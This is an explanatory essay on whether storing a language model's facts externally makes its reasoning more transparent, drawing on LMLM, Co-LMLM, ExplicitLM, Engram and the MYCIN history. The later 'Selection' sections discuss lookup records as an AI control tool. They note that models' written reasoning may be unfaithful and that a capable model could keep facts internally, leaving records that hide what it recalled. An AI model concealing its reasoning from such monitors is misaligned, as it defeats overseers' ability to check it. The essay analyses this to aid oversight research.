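# Does moving a language model's facts into an external store make its reasoning any less opaque?

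## How a model's facts are moved into a separate store

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. During training, the network absorbs many facts, which ordinarily stay inside it in a form that nobody can read or correct one by one. Several research groups now build models that instead keep factual knowledge in a separate store, and they train the network to look facts up there. The remaining network, called the reasoning core or simply the core, determines what to look up and how to use the result.

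The builders of these systems describe them as more transparent than ordinary models because people can open the store and read its entries. One objection is that a store of text entries shows only what the model could consult, and how the core selects, combines and acts on those entries may remain as opaque as before. Whether the objection holds depends partly on where an ordinary model keeps its facts and what exactly the builders take out.

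### Where an ordinary model keeps its facts

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are set during training and determine how the network computes. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing one input. In training, the network predicts each next token in real text by assigning probabilities to the possible tokens. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually followed, the larger the loss. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If the training text repeats often enough that Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769, then parameters that make "1769" likely after "Napoleon was born on August 15" lower the loss, and training moves towards them.

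Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers process each position by itself, and they hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that these layers work as a kind of memory. With x standing for the activations at one position, a feed-forward layer computes

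$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where K and V are tables of parameters and f is a simple function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K, a key, measures how well x fits some pattern. The result sets how much of the corresponding row of V, a value, goes into the layer's output. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students inspect the passages that matched each key best. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, for example phrases ending in a time range, or sentences about television shows. On this view a fact could be a key that responds to talk of Napoleon's birth, with a value that makes the right date likely.

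The same experiments show why nobody can simply read the facts out of the tables. A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory that contributed to it. A network also apparently stores the same fact several times, with each copy tied to a way of asking for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of components that support one fact in one question format. For the official languages of countries, in a model with 7 billion parameters, removing such a set cut performance on its own format by 29% to 89%. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

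The mixture has some order. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found feed-forward neurons, mostly in early layers, that respond to one particular entity under aliases, misspellings and in several languages. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the components of the feed-forward weights that models rely on most when reciting training text. This impaired factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied text. It also impaired arithmetic, so it did not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), lists a competing hypothesis that attention matters more than feed-forward layers for storing knowledge. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*,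 favor the feed-forward account but call fact-storing layers poorly understood.

### One system, step by step

A group at Cornell University tried to prevent the mixture from forming with their limited memory language model (LMLM), introduced in 2025. The fullest account is the conference version by Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. An earlier version, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), explains the idea with a sentence giving the date and place of Napoleon's birth and his mother's name. The parameters should hold the common knowledge that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some time and place, since the same is true of every other person. The method moves the particular date, place and name to the external store because they don't generalize.

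The first step is to mark the facts in the training text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did this for a small set of documents by inserting a lookup just before each fact about a named entity. Each lookup consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. A second model then filtered out lookups that looked malformed or unpredictable. The filter was necessary because GPT-4o processes the whole passage at once and sometimes inserts a lookup that can't be predicted from the preceding words. A network that writes from left to right could not learn to make such a lookup. A third model, the annotator, was trained on the cleaned examples and marked up the full corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting triplets form a database of 54.6 million entries covering 9.5 million entities.

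Zhao and colleagues then trained a new network on the marked-up text by ordinary next-token prediction, with one change to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \, \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here p is the probability that the network, with parameters θ, assigns to token x at position t given all earlier tokens. The factor m is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes a lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The network therefore gets feedback on when to open a lookup and which entity and relation to write, but not on the returned value. The value appears again in the original sentence, where it does count towards the loss, but by then the network only needs to copy it from a few tokens back.

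So the recipe stops rewarding the network for memorising a fact, but doesn't prevent the network from memorising it. Any fact the annotator missed also still counts towards the loss, like any other text.

At run time the network generates text until it produces the marker that opens a lookup, then writes an entity and a relation. The database compares this query with its entries by similarity of meaning, so a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" finds the entry filed under "Birth Date". It returns the value, the program inserts it into the text, and the network continues from there. If no entry is similar enough, the database returns the word "unknown". Zhao and colleagues did not train the network for this case. The lookup record, a log of all queries sent and entries returned while the model produces an answer, is the part of the process that an outsider can read.

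Three tests measure how well this works. For FactScore, the model writes short biographies, a checker breaks them into single claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. For T-REx, the model completes factual statements, and for PopQA, it answers questions about obscure entities.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382M parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
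| 382M parameters, LMLM | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same LMLM, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison, since both networks have the same architecture and training corpus. The LMLM's factual precision in biographies is more than double the ordinary model's. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is about eighteen times the size, is only slightly ahead of the LMLM on two tests and well behind on the third, but it was trained on a much broader range of text, while the LMLM was trained only on Wikipedia. On five standard tests of language understanding, the LMLM did about as well as the ordinary model, so the gain in precision came without a visible loss there.

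The experimenters also raised the probability of the lookup markers in the biography test and forced a lookup at the gap in T-REx. The scores therefore reflect what the core can do with the store, and are weaker evidence of how reliably it would look facts up without this help.

The third row helps show how much factual knowledge has left the core. On T-REx, the LMLM without its database scores well below the ordinary network at all four network sizes that Zhao and colleagues trained. The FactScore results are less clear. The drop from 14.0 to 12.8 is small, and the two smallest LMLMs without a database scored higher than their ordinary counterparts (14.9 against 10.7, and 11.3 against 10.1). Networks this small get few biographical facts right even with ordinary training, so FactScore is a poor test of whether facts have been removed. The core also still completes 38.5% of the T-REx statements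 by itself. Some of those completions may be good guesses, and some are presumably residual facts, ones the core still holds in its parameters although they were meant for the store. Zhao and colleagues concede that some knowledge remains.

### Which stores people can read

In LMLM both the query and the entry are text. That is one of three designs in current use, and they differ in how much a person can read:

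- **Readable entries, readable queries.** LMLM is the example. A person can see that the core asked for Napoleon's birth date and what it got.
- **Readable entries, vector queries.** In the successor system that Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-LMLM*, the store returns text, but the query is a list of numbers taken from the core's activations.
- **Tables of learned vectors.** In Engram, the subject of *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the last few tokens determine which rows of a table the network fetches, and the rows contain learned numbers that nobody can read as statements.

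The unreadable design has gone furthest towards practical use. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses Engram layers in its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The LMLM and Co-LMLM networks, by contrast, have fewer than 400 million parameters each. Whether external memory makes a model more transparent therefore depends on the design, since a table of learned vectors gives an outsider no text to inspect.

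All three differ from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of connecting a language model to a body of documents. In RAG, a search program finds passages that resemble the question and puts them before it in the model's input. The model has normally already had ordinary training when the documents are attached, so its parameters hold a copy of the facts. It may answer from that copy even when the passages contradict it, and deleting a document doesn't change the copy.

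The three designs above introduce the store during pre-training, but only LMLM and Co-LMLM also exclude the stored facts from the loss. Engram is better described as a supplement. Its table trains along with the network, and what it retrieves goes directly into the activations instead of into the text, which is how *TF-Engram* (2026) distinguishes it from RAG.

RAG does better than LMLM on some tests. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on networks with 355 million parameters. LMLM did better on FactScore (23.9 against 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 against 37.5), while RAG did better on T-REx (75.8 against 58.7), probably because the T-REx statements come from Wikipedia and the search can find them almost word for word. The two methods can also work together, and the distinction between them is already becoming less clear. The network in *Search From the Start* (2026) learns to search during pre-training,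 as an LMLM does, but retrieves whole passages, as RAG does.

### What the builders promise

Zhao and colleagues complain that neural language models are black boxes, with linguistic patterns and facts spread over "billions of opaque parameters". They propose "explicit, editable, and verifiable knowledge bases" instead. They want knowledge to be modular, so that an operator can add or remove it to suit each use. In their example, a restaurant chain's customer service agent should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. They also expect attempts to reach knowledge outside the store to show up as failed lookups, and they say that errors from a noisy database or a bad match are easy to trace. These claims concern what the model knows and where a given statement came from. The paper mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, only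 as a field that might one day be combined with LMLMs.

In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that researchers cannot determine which facts inform an ordinary model's reasoning or verify that the reasoning steps are correct. They add a memory bank of one million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 tokens, that every layer of the network can read from. The query is a vector. The first stage of retrieval narrows the entries to a short list, and the second picks one. Because the entries are made of tokens, anyone can decode them into text, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the design provides "unprecedented transparency into their knowledge utilization".

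Yu and colleagues' own figures support a weaker claim. By default, only 20% of the bank consists of curated facts that stay fixed during training. The other 80% changes as the network learns, and they intend it for grammar and loose associations. These entries decode into words, but the words may not state anything a reader could check.

Yu and colleagues rely mainly on hit rates to link memory to answers, using a test where the model must infer how two entities are related. At least one layer fetched a relevant entry for 65% to 71% of the questions the model answered correctly, against 21% to 37% of those it got wrong. The association is strong, but roughly three in ten correct answers came without any relevant entry, and the memory bank does not explain those. In a further experiment, they swapped in the most relevant entry at two layers where hits were frequent. Accuracy rose by 2.11 percentage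 points on average, which suggests that the choice of entry affects the answer less than the hit rates alone would imply.

Feldman and colleagues, writing a year after the first LMLM paper, are more careful. They also list monitoring, auditing and overall transparency among the benefits of moving knowledge out of the network, but only "if the pathways for using knowledge remain legible".

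## The argument, premise by premise

The objection begins with Feldman and colleagues' proviso about legible pathways, and critics have so far aimed it mainly at RAG. In *Supersizing Transformers*, an undated post from the company Normal Computing, Klett and Ahle note that a RAG system chooses its documents before the model starts writing. They argue that the best anyone can then do to explain the answer is "report which text was included in the prompt itself". It remains unknown which parts of that text the model used.

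Saxena and Gaur (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, call the same shortfall "nominal transparency". In their medical example, a system may retrieve and display the correct clinical guidelines but still get the order of steps wrong, recommending therapy before anyone has assessed the patient's risk.

Both pairs of authors recommended alternatives of their own, which also have problems. Klett and Ahle propose a network that attends to stored text in every layer. They use its attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each stored word, to highlight the text it used. But when discussing RAG, they acknowledge that people have questioned how much such weights explain.

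In LMLM the core writes its own queries, so the lookup record contains something that a list of RAG documents lacks, namely what the core asked for. For a system with a readable store, the objection therefore needs a more careful statement:

1. A readable store shows which facts are available to the core.
2. An answer also depends on which facts the core selects, how it combines them and what it does with the result.
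3. The core does these three things in parameters and activations that the store does not display.
4. Moving the facts into the store leaves the core's way of computing unchanged.

Conclusion: the core is as opaque as before.

Premise 1 is true of LMLM's store, although the store is too large to read through and an inspector would have to search for the relevant entries. The premise is false of Engram's tables of learned numbers. Saxena and Gaur's medical case illustrates premise 2, as does a remark in *ProvenAI* (2026) that when a model receives ten passages and cites two, its answer may still depend partly on the other eight. Premise 3 needs a small qualification, because the store doesn't show the core's selections but the lookup record shows their outcome, in the form of queries. The record omits the computation that led to one query rather than another, and everything the core does after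 the last entry comes back.

Premises 1 to 3 support only the weak claim, that reading the store does not by itself explain how the core reasons. The conclusion is the strong claim, that the core is no easier to understand than the network was before the facts were moved out, and it depends on premise 4. Suppose a core only copied the last value it received. Premises 1 to 3 would still be true of it, since the copying would also take place in parameters and activations, but it would be far easier to understand than an ordinary language model.

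### Two cores with the same lookup record

The weak claim leaves a lot open, as an invented example shows. A store holds three records relevant to a firm called Halden Tools, and someone asks which country the firm's customer is based in. The core makes three lookups and answers "Austria".

| Query | Entry returned |
|---|---|
| Halden Tools, Customer | Brandt Optics |
| Brandt Optics, City | Graz |
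| Graz, Country | Austria |

One core reaches the answer by chaining the facts. It copies "Brandt Optics" from the first entry into the second query, copies "Graz" from the second entry into the third query, and copies the value from the third entry into its answer. Another core has memorized the whole sequence, because this question always came with the same three queries and the answer "Austria" in its training text. The entries it gets back don't affect what it writes.

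The two lookup records are identical, so even someone who thinks queries reveal the core's thinking would see no difference between the two cases. An inspector could tell the cores apart by changing a record in the store and asking again, but that would be an experiment on the core rather than a reading of the lookup record.

The habit core is plausible. LMLM's training loss includes the queries and the names in them, so training rewards the network for writing "Brandt Optics" at the start of the second query, whether it copies the name from the first entry or has memorised it. Copying is probably easier to learn over millions of entries, because one procedure covers them all. But memorising would lower the loss about as well for a sequence that recurs often in the training text.

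None of this supports the strong claim. An ordinary model without a store could also reach "Austria" by either route, and the inspector would then have only the answer as evidence. The habit core is also the easier of the two to explain, since one sentence describes it completely. A core can have either fault, opacity or bad reasoning, without the other.

### An earlier case: MYCIN

More than forty years ago, researchers encountered a system whose knowledge was readable but whose strategy was hidden, and it had no neural network. The system was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that came from doctors, and the program could print them in English. When a user typed WHY in reply to one of its questions, MYCIN showed the rule it was trying to apply.

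William Clancey, a member of the group, set out to teach medical students from these rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983), he reported that GUIDON could not fully convey MYCIN's approach to a problem, because the strategy was implicit in the order of the conditions inside the rules.

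Rule 535 is an example. Clancey gives a simplified version in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of the paper. Under this rule, if the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is some evidence for the bacteria *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (strength 0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

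The order of those five conditions makes no logical difference. But MYCIN checked them one after another, and to check a condition it applied further rules or asked the user a question. It considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis, and both before the particular organism, so it worked from broad categories of disease to narrow ones. It also checked age before alcoholism, so it never asked whether a child was an alcoholic. Clancey and Letsinger point out in *NEOMYCIN* that nothing in the system recorded that this order mattered, or how age and alcoholism are related.

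Some of the order was arbitrary. MYCIN tried whole rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which the team had entered the rules. A question about alcoholism, from Rule 535, could therefore come before one about steroids, from Rule 543, and a student might mistake that sequence for medical judgment. The rule base did not mark which order was deliberate and which was accidental.

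To recover the strategy, Clancey analysed the entire rule set and listed the program's goals in the order it settled them. The list starts with whether there is an infection, then covers what kind it is and whether any cultures are contaminated, and ends with the specific bacteria that treatment should cover. Rewriting the rules around an explicit strategy then took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them.

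The rewritten system, NEOMYCIN, had an explicit tree of diseases and separate rules for relations such as the one between age and alcoholism. Its strategy consisted of meta-rules, which are rules about what to pursue next. For example, when two candidate diagnoses differed in some feature of the disease process, one meta-rule had the system ask a question that would separate them. Clancey and Letsinger also changed the interpreter, the program that applies the rules, so that incoming symptoms could suggest new hypotheses.

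NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy to users as well as its individual steps. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels attribute this to representing strategy explicitly and separately from medical facts. But Clancey found that some of the strategy was still implicit. The order of the meta-rules favored alternative diagnoses at the same level of the disease tree over more specific ones, and no rule stated that preference.

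This history is good evidence for the weak claim. People could always read MYCIN's rules, but they got an account of its strategy only when its builders wrote one down. The history also offers some encouragement for separating facts from reasoning, since NEOMYCIN did so and became easier to explain. But NEOMYCIN's builders put both the facts and the reasoning into readable form, while LMLM's builders have done this only for the facts.

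The comparison fails because the interpreters differ. MYCIN's interpreter used a short procedure called backward chaining, which starts from a goal, finds the rules that could settle it, and treats their conditions as new goals. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the MYCIN experiments, the procedure was simple enough to explain quickly to an expert writing rules. Clancey could therefore work out MYCIN's strategy on paper from the rules and the procedure. Nobody has an equally short description of a neural core, and most of what determines its strategy is outside the store.

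If MYCIN's readable rules failed to reveal its strategy even with a simple interpreter, a readable store will reveal less about a neural core. But MYCIN provides no evidence on the strong claim. Its interpreter never contained the medical facts, so there was no earlier version with the facts inside to compare it with.

### Opacity as a matter of effort

The strong claim assumes that opacity comes in degrees, which the best-known definition does not readily allow. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher writing about computer simulations, called a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. By this standard, an ordinary language model and a core without facts are both opaque, however much one may improve on the other, because nobody knows every relevant step in either.

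Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also finds the definition unclear about what counts as an element. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at one moment, a scientist may well know them all. If they are single additions, it's doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, so one method can be more opaque than another.

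The difficulty also depends on who is examining the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that opacity is relative to a person, and that for many people the values of learned parameters would be the wrong kind of explanation anyway. Clancey took a similar view of MYCIN in a retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), asking why a separate rule linking age to alcoholism should count as more explicit than the order of two conditions, when MYCIN understood alcoholism in neither case. The same article treats a "glass box" design as a relation between the design and a community's practices, not as a property of the system alone.

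To compare a core with an ordinary model, we can define the opacity of either as the effort a given inspector needs to explain, predict or alter its behaviour to a given accuracy. Effort could be measured in hours of work, computing time or the number of experiments. The accuracy target might be to predict, for nine out of ten new questions, whether the core will chain two facts correctly. The inspector might be a researcher with access to every parameter or an auditor who has only the lookup record, and the two may well disagree about how opaque the core is.

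A fair comparison holds all of this constant and examines the same behaviour in both systems. Otherwise, a core that can do less would count as more transparent only because there is less to explain.

It is also possible to succeed at one of the three tasks without succeeding at the others. An engineer may learn to alter a core's behaviour reliably, for example by training it further, without being able to explain it. An accurate explanation of how a core handles one question may be little help in predicting how it will handle the next.

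The definition covers the trained core, not how training produced its parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the opacity of that process learning opacity. According to the paper, even full access to the learning mechanism does not remove it. The builders of external stores have not promised to remove it either.

### The core and the whole system

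The whole system, which consists of the core, the store and the search program that matches queries with entries, may become less opaque even if the core does not. Suppose a model states Napoleon's date of birth, and an inspector wants to know why it gave that date. With an ordinary model, the inspector would have to locate the fact among the parameters, where Elhelo and colleagues found separate copies for separate ways of asking. With LMLM, the inspector reads the query and the returned date, and then needs to establish only that the core copied the date, so most of the work of answering this question is no longer necessary.

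The external store helps most when a single entry settles the answer. It helps less as more of the answer depends on what the core does with several entries, as in the Halden Tools example.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, recount the philosopher Creel's distinction between three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how the code realises it, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, including its input data. A lookup record provides the third kind. An inspector could collect thousands of these records and still be unsure what procedure the core follows, although a large collection would at least rule some procedures out.

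Doboszewski and Elder also argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. A readable store allows such a check for single facts, because anyone can compare the date in the answer with the date in the entry. When the core draws a conclusion from several facts, the store may contain nothing to compare it with, so the check has to come from somewhere else. An opaque core is therefore less of a problem for people who want only correct dates than for people who rely on its inferences.

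An external store can make the whole system more opaque in other ways. Saxena and Gaur complain that ordinary RAG uses neural networks to find and rank documents, so developers cannot tell why a particular document came up. LMLM's matching by similarity of meaning has a milder form of this problem. When a wrong entry comes back, the lookup record shows the mismatch, but not why the matching program scored the query and the entry as similar.

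Zhao and colleagues and their critics could both be right, because the promises and the objection are partly about different things. The promises concern the whole system, while the critics doubt that anyone can follow the reasoning inside the core.

### Why premise 4 needs evidence

Whether the core has become any less opaque depends on premise 4, that moving the facts leaves its way of computing unchanged. This premise is less plausible than the phrase "moving the facts" makes it sound, because Zhao and colleagues trained a new network instead of taking the facts out of a finished one. The new network was not guaranteed to learn the same internal procedures as an ordinary network.

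The premise could be wrong in a way that helps the builders. The damage to arithmetic in Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests that facts and reasoning share some parameters in an ordinary network. A core that holds fewer facts might therefore have reasoning that is easier to trace, because less unrelated material would be mixed in with it.

The premise could also fail because the core becomes harder to understand. The core has to learn when to look something up and how to word the query, which an ordinary network doesn't. Parameters that no longer hold facts may take on other computations that are harder to follow. If some facts remain in the core, an answer can come from either the core or the store, and the inspector has to find out which. The strong claim would still hold in this case, because it requires only that the core be no easier to understand.

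Similar test scores don't show that two models process language in much the same way. LMLM scored close to the ordinary model on language understanding, but the two cores in the Halden Tools example also give the same answer, using procedures that have almost nothing in common.

Premise 4 is also almost certainly false of LMLM if taken literally, because the core opens a lookup and copies a value where an ordinary network would complete the fact from its parameters. A critic could weaken the premise to say that the core does compute differently, but that the differences make it no easier to explain, predict or alter. That may well be true, but it only restates the strong claim, so it can't be a reason to believe it. The support has to come from measurements on actual cores, with and without their facts.

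## Selection: what the record of lookups reveals

Of the three things the core does with facts, selecting them should be the easiest to observe, because each selection leaves a trace in the lookup record. *A Technique of Pure Reason* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that language models will give up much of their stored knowledge, get better at reasoning, and take their facts from tools and databases. It also predicts that this will help with AI control (keeping a model in check whatever its aims are) but not with alignment (giving it the right aims).

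Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Inspectors find this text useful, but they can't rely on it as a complete or honest account of how the model reached its answer. *A Technique of Pure Reason* argues that if a model depended on outside facts, inspectors could also see which facts it was recalling, and therefore what it was thinking about. It argues that these lookups would be much harder to fake than written reasoning, because the model can't do the task without loading the information.

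The best case against the objection is that a model can't get a fact that exists only in the store without looking it up, whereas it can take a reasoning step without writing it down. But a lookup doesn't show that the model used the fact, since the core can always fetch facts it has no use for.

The argument depends on queries being readable, so that an inspector can see both the query and the result. The core must also query the store whenever its answer depends on a stored fact. Finally, the core must retain no facts itself, because otherwise it can answer correctly without a lookup.

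Co-LMLM, the successor to LMLM, is a good test case because Feldman and colleagues published results that bear on each of these conditions. Its networks have at most 360 million parameters, and there is no sign that they conceal anything. The results therefore show how complete a lookup record is when the core has no incentive to hide what it recalls, but not how hard it would be for a more capable model with such an incentive to fake the record.

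### How Co-LMLM looks up a fact

Co-LMLM differs from LMLM mainly in its query. When the core is about to state a fact, it produces a special token that opens a lookup. The core's activations at that token, called its hidden state, serve as the query. Every entry in the store has a key, which is also a list of numbers, and the search program finds the key nearest to the query. It then inserts that key's text, usually a short phrase such as a name or a date, and the core continues from there. For example, when asked who wrote *Smoke*, the core immediately opened a lookup, received "Lisa Unger", and wrote the name.

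The core has to learn to produce hidden states close to the right keys. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents. For each fact, it also wrote a question that someone might type into a search engine and a short paraphrase of the answer. In an article on the painter Stefan Gierowski, the marked fact might be "21 May 1925", the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" and the paraphrase "May 21, 1925". Two smaller models learned from these examples and then annotated the rest of the training text.

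The questions help to train the match between queries and keys, through a second loss called a contrastive loss. Its usual form is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q, k^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s(q, k_j)/\tau)}$$

Here q is the query, k⁺ is the key of the right fact, and the sum runs over that key and the keys of other facts. The function s measures similarity. The loss is small when the query is much closer to the right key than to the others. A small τ magnifies slight differences in similarity. Feldman and colleagues set τ to 0.07, multiplied this loss by 0.25, and added it to the ordinary next-token loss.

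A store built from Wikipedia has 240 million entries, and one that also covers FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, has 2.2 billion. If no key is similar enough to the query, the program inserts nothing and the core continues. Feldman and colleagues chose this so that the model could still answer when the store lacks a fact. The choice is sensible for accuracy, but it relies on the core retaining some facts.

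### The price of a readable query

Co-LMLM's lookup record shows the returned text, but the query in it is only a list of numbers. As long as the right entry comes back, the inspector loses little, because the entry makes it easy to guess what the query was for.

The loss is greater when the lookup goes wrong. Asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then a description of an American photographic magazine. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to the literal word "photo" in the title. That's plausible, but the returned text would look the same if the core had produced a query about photography instead of the film. A written query such as "The Photo, Director" would have shown which explanation was right. An inspector could estimate the numerical query's content from the twenty entries nearest to it, but the estimate would be rough at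 best and limited to what the store contains.

Written queries have a further advantage over written reasoning. The search program receives only the words of the query, so those words determine which entry it returns, whereas a model's answer need not follow from its written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also built a version of LMLM that restricts the core to queries that match existing entries. This prevents some failed lookups, but the record no longer shows what query the core would have written without the restriction.

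Feldman and colleagues measured how readable queries affect performance by training a variant called LMLM-Asker on the same annotated text. This model writes a question in plain English before each fact, and a separate encoder turns the question into numbers for the search. The tests included SimpleQA, which has deliberately difficult questions with a single indisputable answer, and TriviaQA, which covers general trivia.

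| | Written question (LMLM-Asker) | Hidden state (Co-LMLM) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| TriviaQA | 15.4 | 36.9 |
| PopQA | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| T-REx | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| FactScore | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Time to form one query | 28.6 ms | 2.2 ms |

The written question takes about 13 times as long to produce, mainly because the core has to generate some 13 extra tokens. These times exclude the search, so a complete answer doesn't take 13 times as long. Lower accuracy is a more serious drawback, as the readable version gets only about a third as many questions right on SimpleQA.

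Feldman and colleagues also compared Co-LMLM with a rebuilt version of the original LMLM. They say Co-LMLM did better partly because a hidden state can draw on all the preceding text, while a short written query can't. If that also explains the gap in the table, the extra accuracy comes from information the inspector can't read, which is a problem for the window argument.

Some of the gap may be due to poorer matching rather than readability, because Co-LMLM learned to match queries with keys during training, while LMLM-Asker used a ready-made encoder.

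Later results suggest that the loss in performance can be smaller. QueryLM, the network in *Search From the Start*, writes ordinary search queries. On eight question-answering tests, with both systems drawing on similar sources, QueryLM averaged 19.8% and Co-LMLM 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

However, the two systems did better on different kinds of test, which the averages don't show. On the four tests that mainly require single facts, Co-LMLM averaged 31.4% and QueryLM 27.2%, mostly because Co-LMLM did much better on PopQA. On the four that require connecting several pieces of evidence, QueryLM averaged 12.5% and Co-LMLM 6.9%. QueryLM receives up to eight sentences per lookup, while Co-LMLM receives a phrase. The longer text may help when a question requires more than one fact, but it also brings back the difficulty that Klett and Ahle described for RAG. The inspector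 can read the core's query but then has to work out which of the returned sentences mattered.

### Wrong lookups and missing ones

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen PopQA questions to see where Co-LMLM goes wrong. The core answered 55 correctly. In 32 of the 45 errors, it opened a lookup in the right place, but none of the returned text contained the answer. In 12, it never looked up the relevant fact. In only one, the lookup returned the right entry but the core did not state it in its answer.

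The lookup record let the experimenters separate bad retrievals from missing ones, whereas an ordinary model would have left them only a wrong answer. The record also suggests that nearly all the failures lie in selection. But each PopQA question needs only one fact, so once the right entry has been retrieved, the core has little to do except copy it. One misuse in 45 errors is therefore weak evidence about questions where the core has to combine several entries.

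Some of the wrong retrievals came from ambiguous questions. Asked who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, the core retrieved Bob Woodward, but the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman. In other cases, the search may have failed or the right fact may never have entered the store, and Feldman and colleagues could not always check which.

The lookups the core didn't make are harder to explain from the record. When asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, a silent comedy, the core looked up the film's year, genre and director, but never the screenwriter. It seems to have been writing the opening of an encyclopedia article. When the experimenters forced a lookup directly after the question, the store returned the right name. So the store held the fact and the core could form a query that found it, but nothing in the record explains why the core didn't do so unprompted.

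The experimenters then forced a lookup after each of the 1,399 questions in the full set, but let the core write the query. This made 101 wrong answers right and 63 right ones wrong, changing the result on 164 questions, or about 12% of the test, though the score rose by only 2.7 points, from 50.6% to 53.3%. The same intervention raised the scores on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and T-REx by 4.8 to 6.4 points.

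The 101 corrections show that Co-LMLM's lookups are far from complete. The 63 spoiled answers are more ambiguous. An early lookup may have returned a wrong entry, which the core copied, when a few words later it would have formed a better query. Or the core may have been about to give the right answer from its own parameters. The totals don't distinguish between these, but either way the timing of a lookup matters a good deal, and the record contains only the outcome of the decision about when to look something up.

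A missing lookup is a bigger problem for the window argument when the core gets the answer right than when it gets the answer wrong. If the answer is wrong, the core probably didn't have the fact, and the record correctly shows that it never obtained it, so the missing lookup isn't a serious problem.

### Facts that stay in the core

On the download page for *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, the largest Co-LMLM model, lil-lab's developers write that it retrieves facts from an external index "instead of storing it in its weights". In their own paper, Feldman and colleagues tested this by blocking the tokens that open a lookup, so that the core had to write everything from its parameters. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same collections of text.

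| | Ordinary network | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that the method moves factual knowledge out of the parameters, and the TriviaQA and T-REx results support this. Without lookups, the core scores half as high as the ordinary network on TriviaQA and about a third lower on T-REx. But the core still answers some questions correctly without the store. Assuming it also gets those right with the store, it could have supplied by itself about 2% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, a quarter on TriviaQA, a third on PopQA and 61% on T-REx.

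The core gave every correct answer in the last column with an empty lookup record. If some of these answers come from memory, an empty record doesn't show that the core recalled nothing. The problem is worse for intermediate steps, because they need not appear in the answer. In the Halden Tools example, a core that remembered where Brandt Optics is based could look up the customer's name and then write "Austria" directly. An inspector might notice that the record doesn't connect Brandt Optics with Austria, but only because this chain is short and every link is obvious. In a long answer that draws on dozens of facts, an inspector could easily miss a few unrecorded ones.

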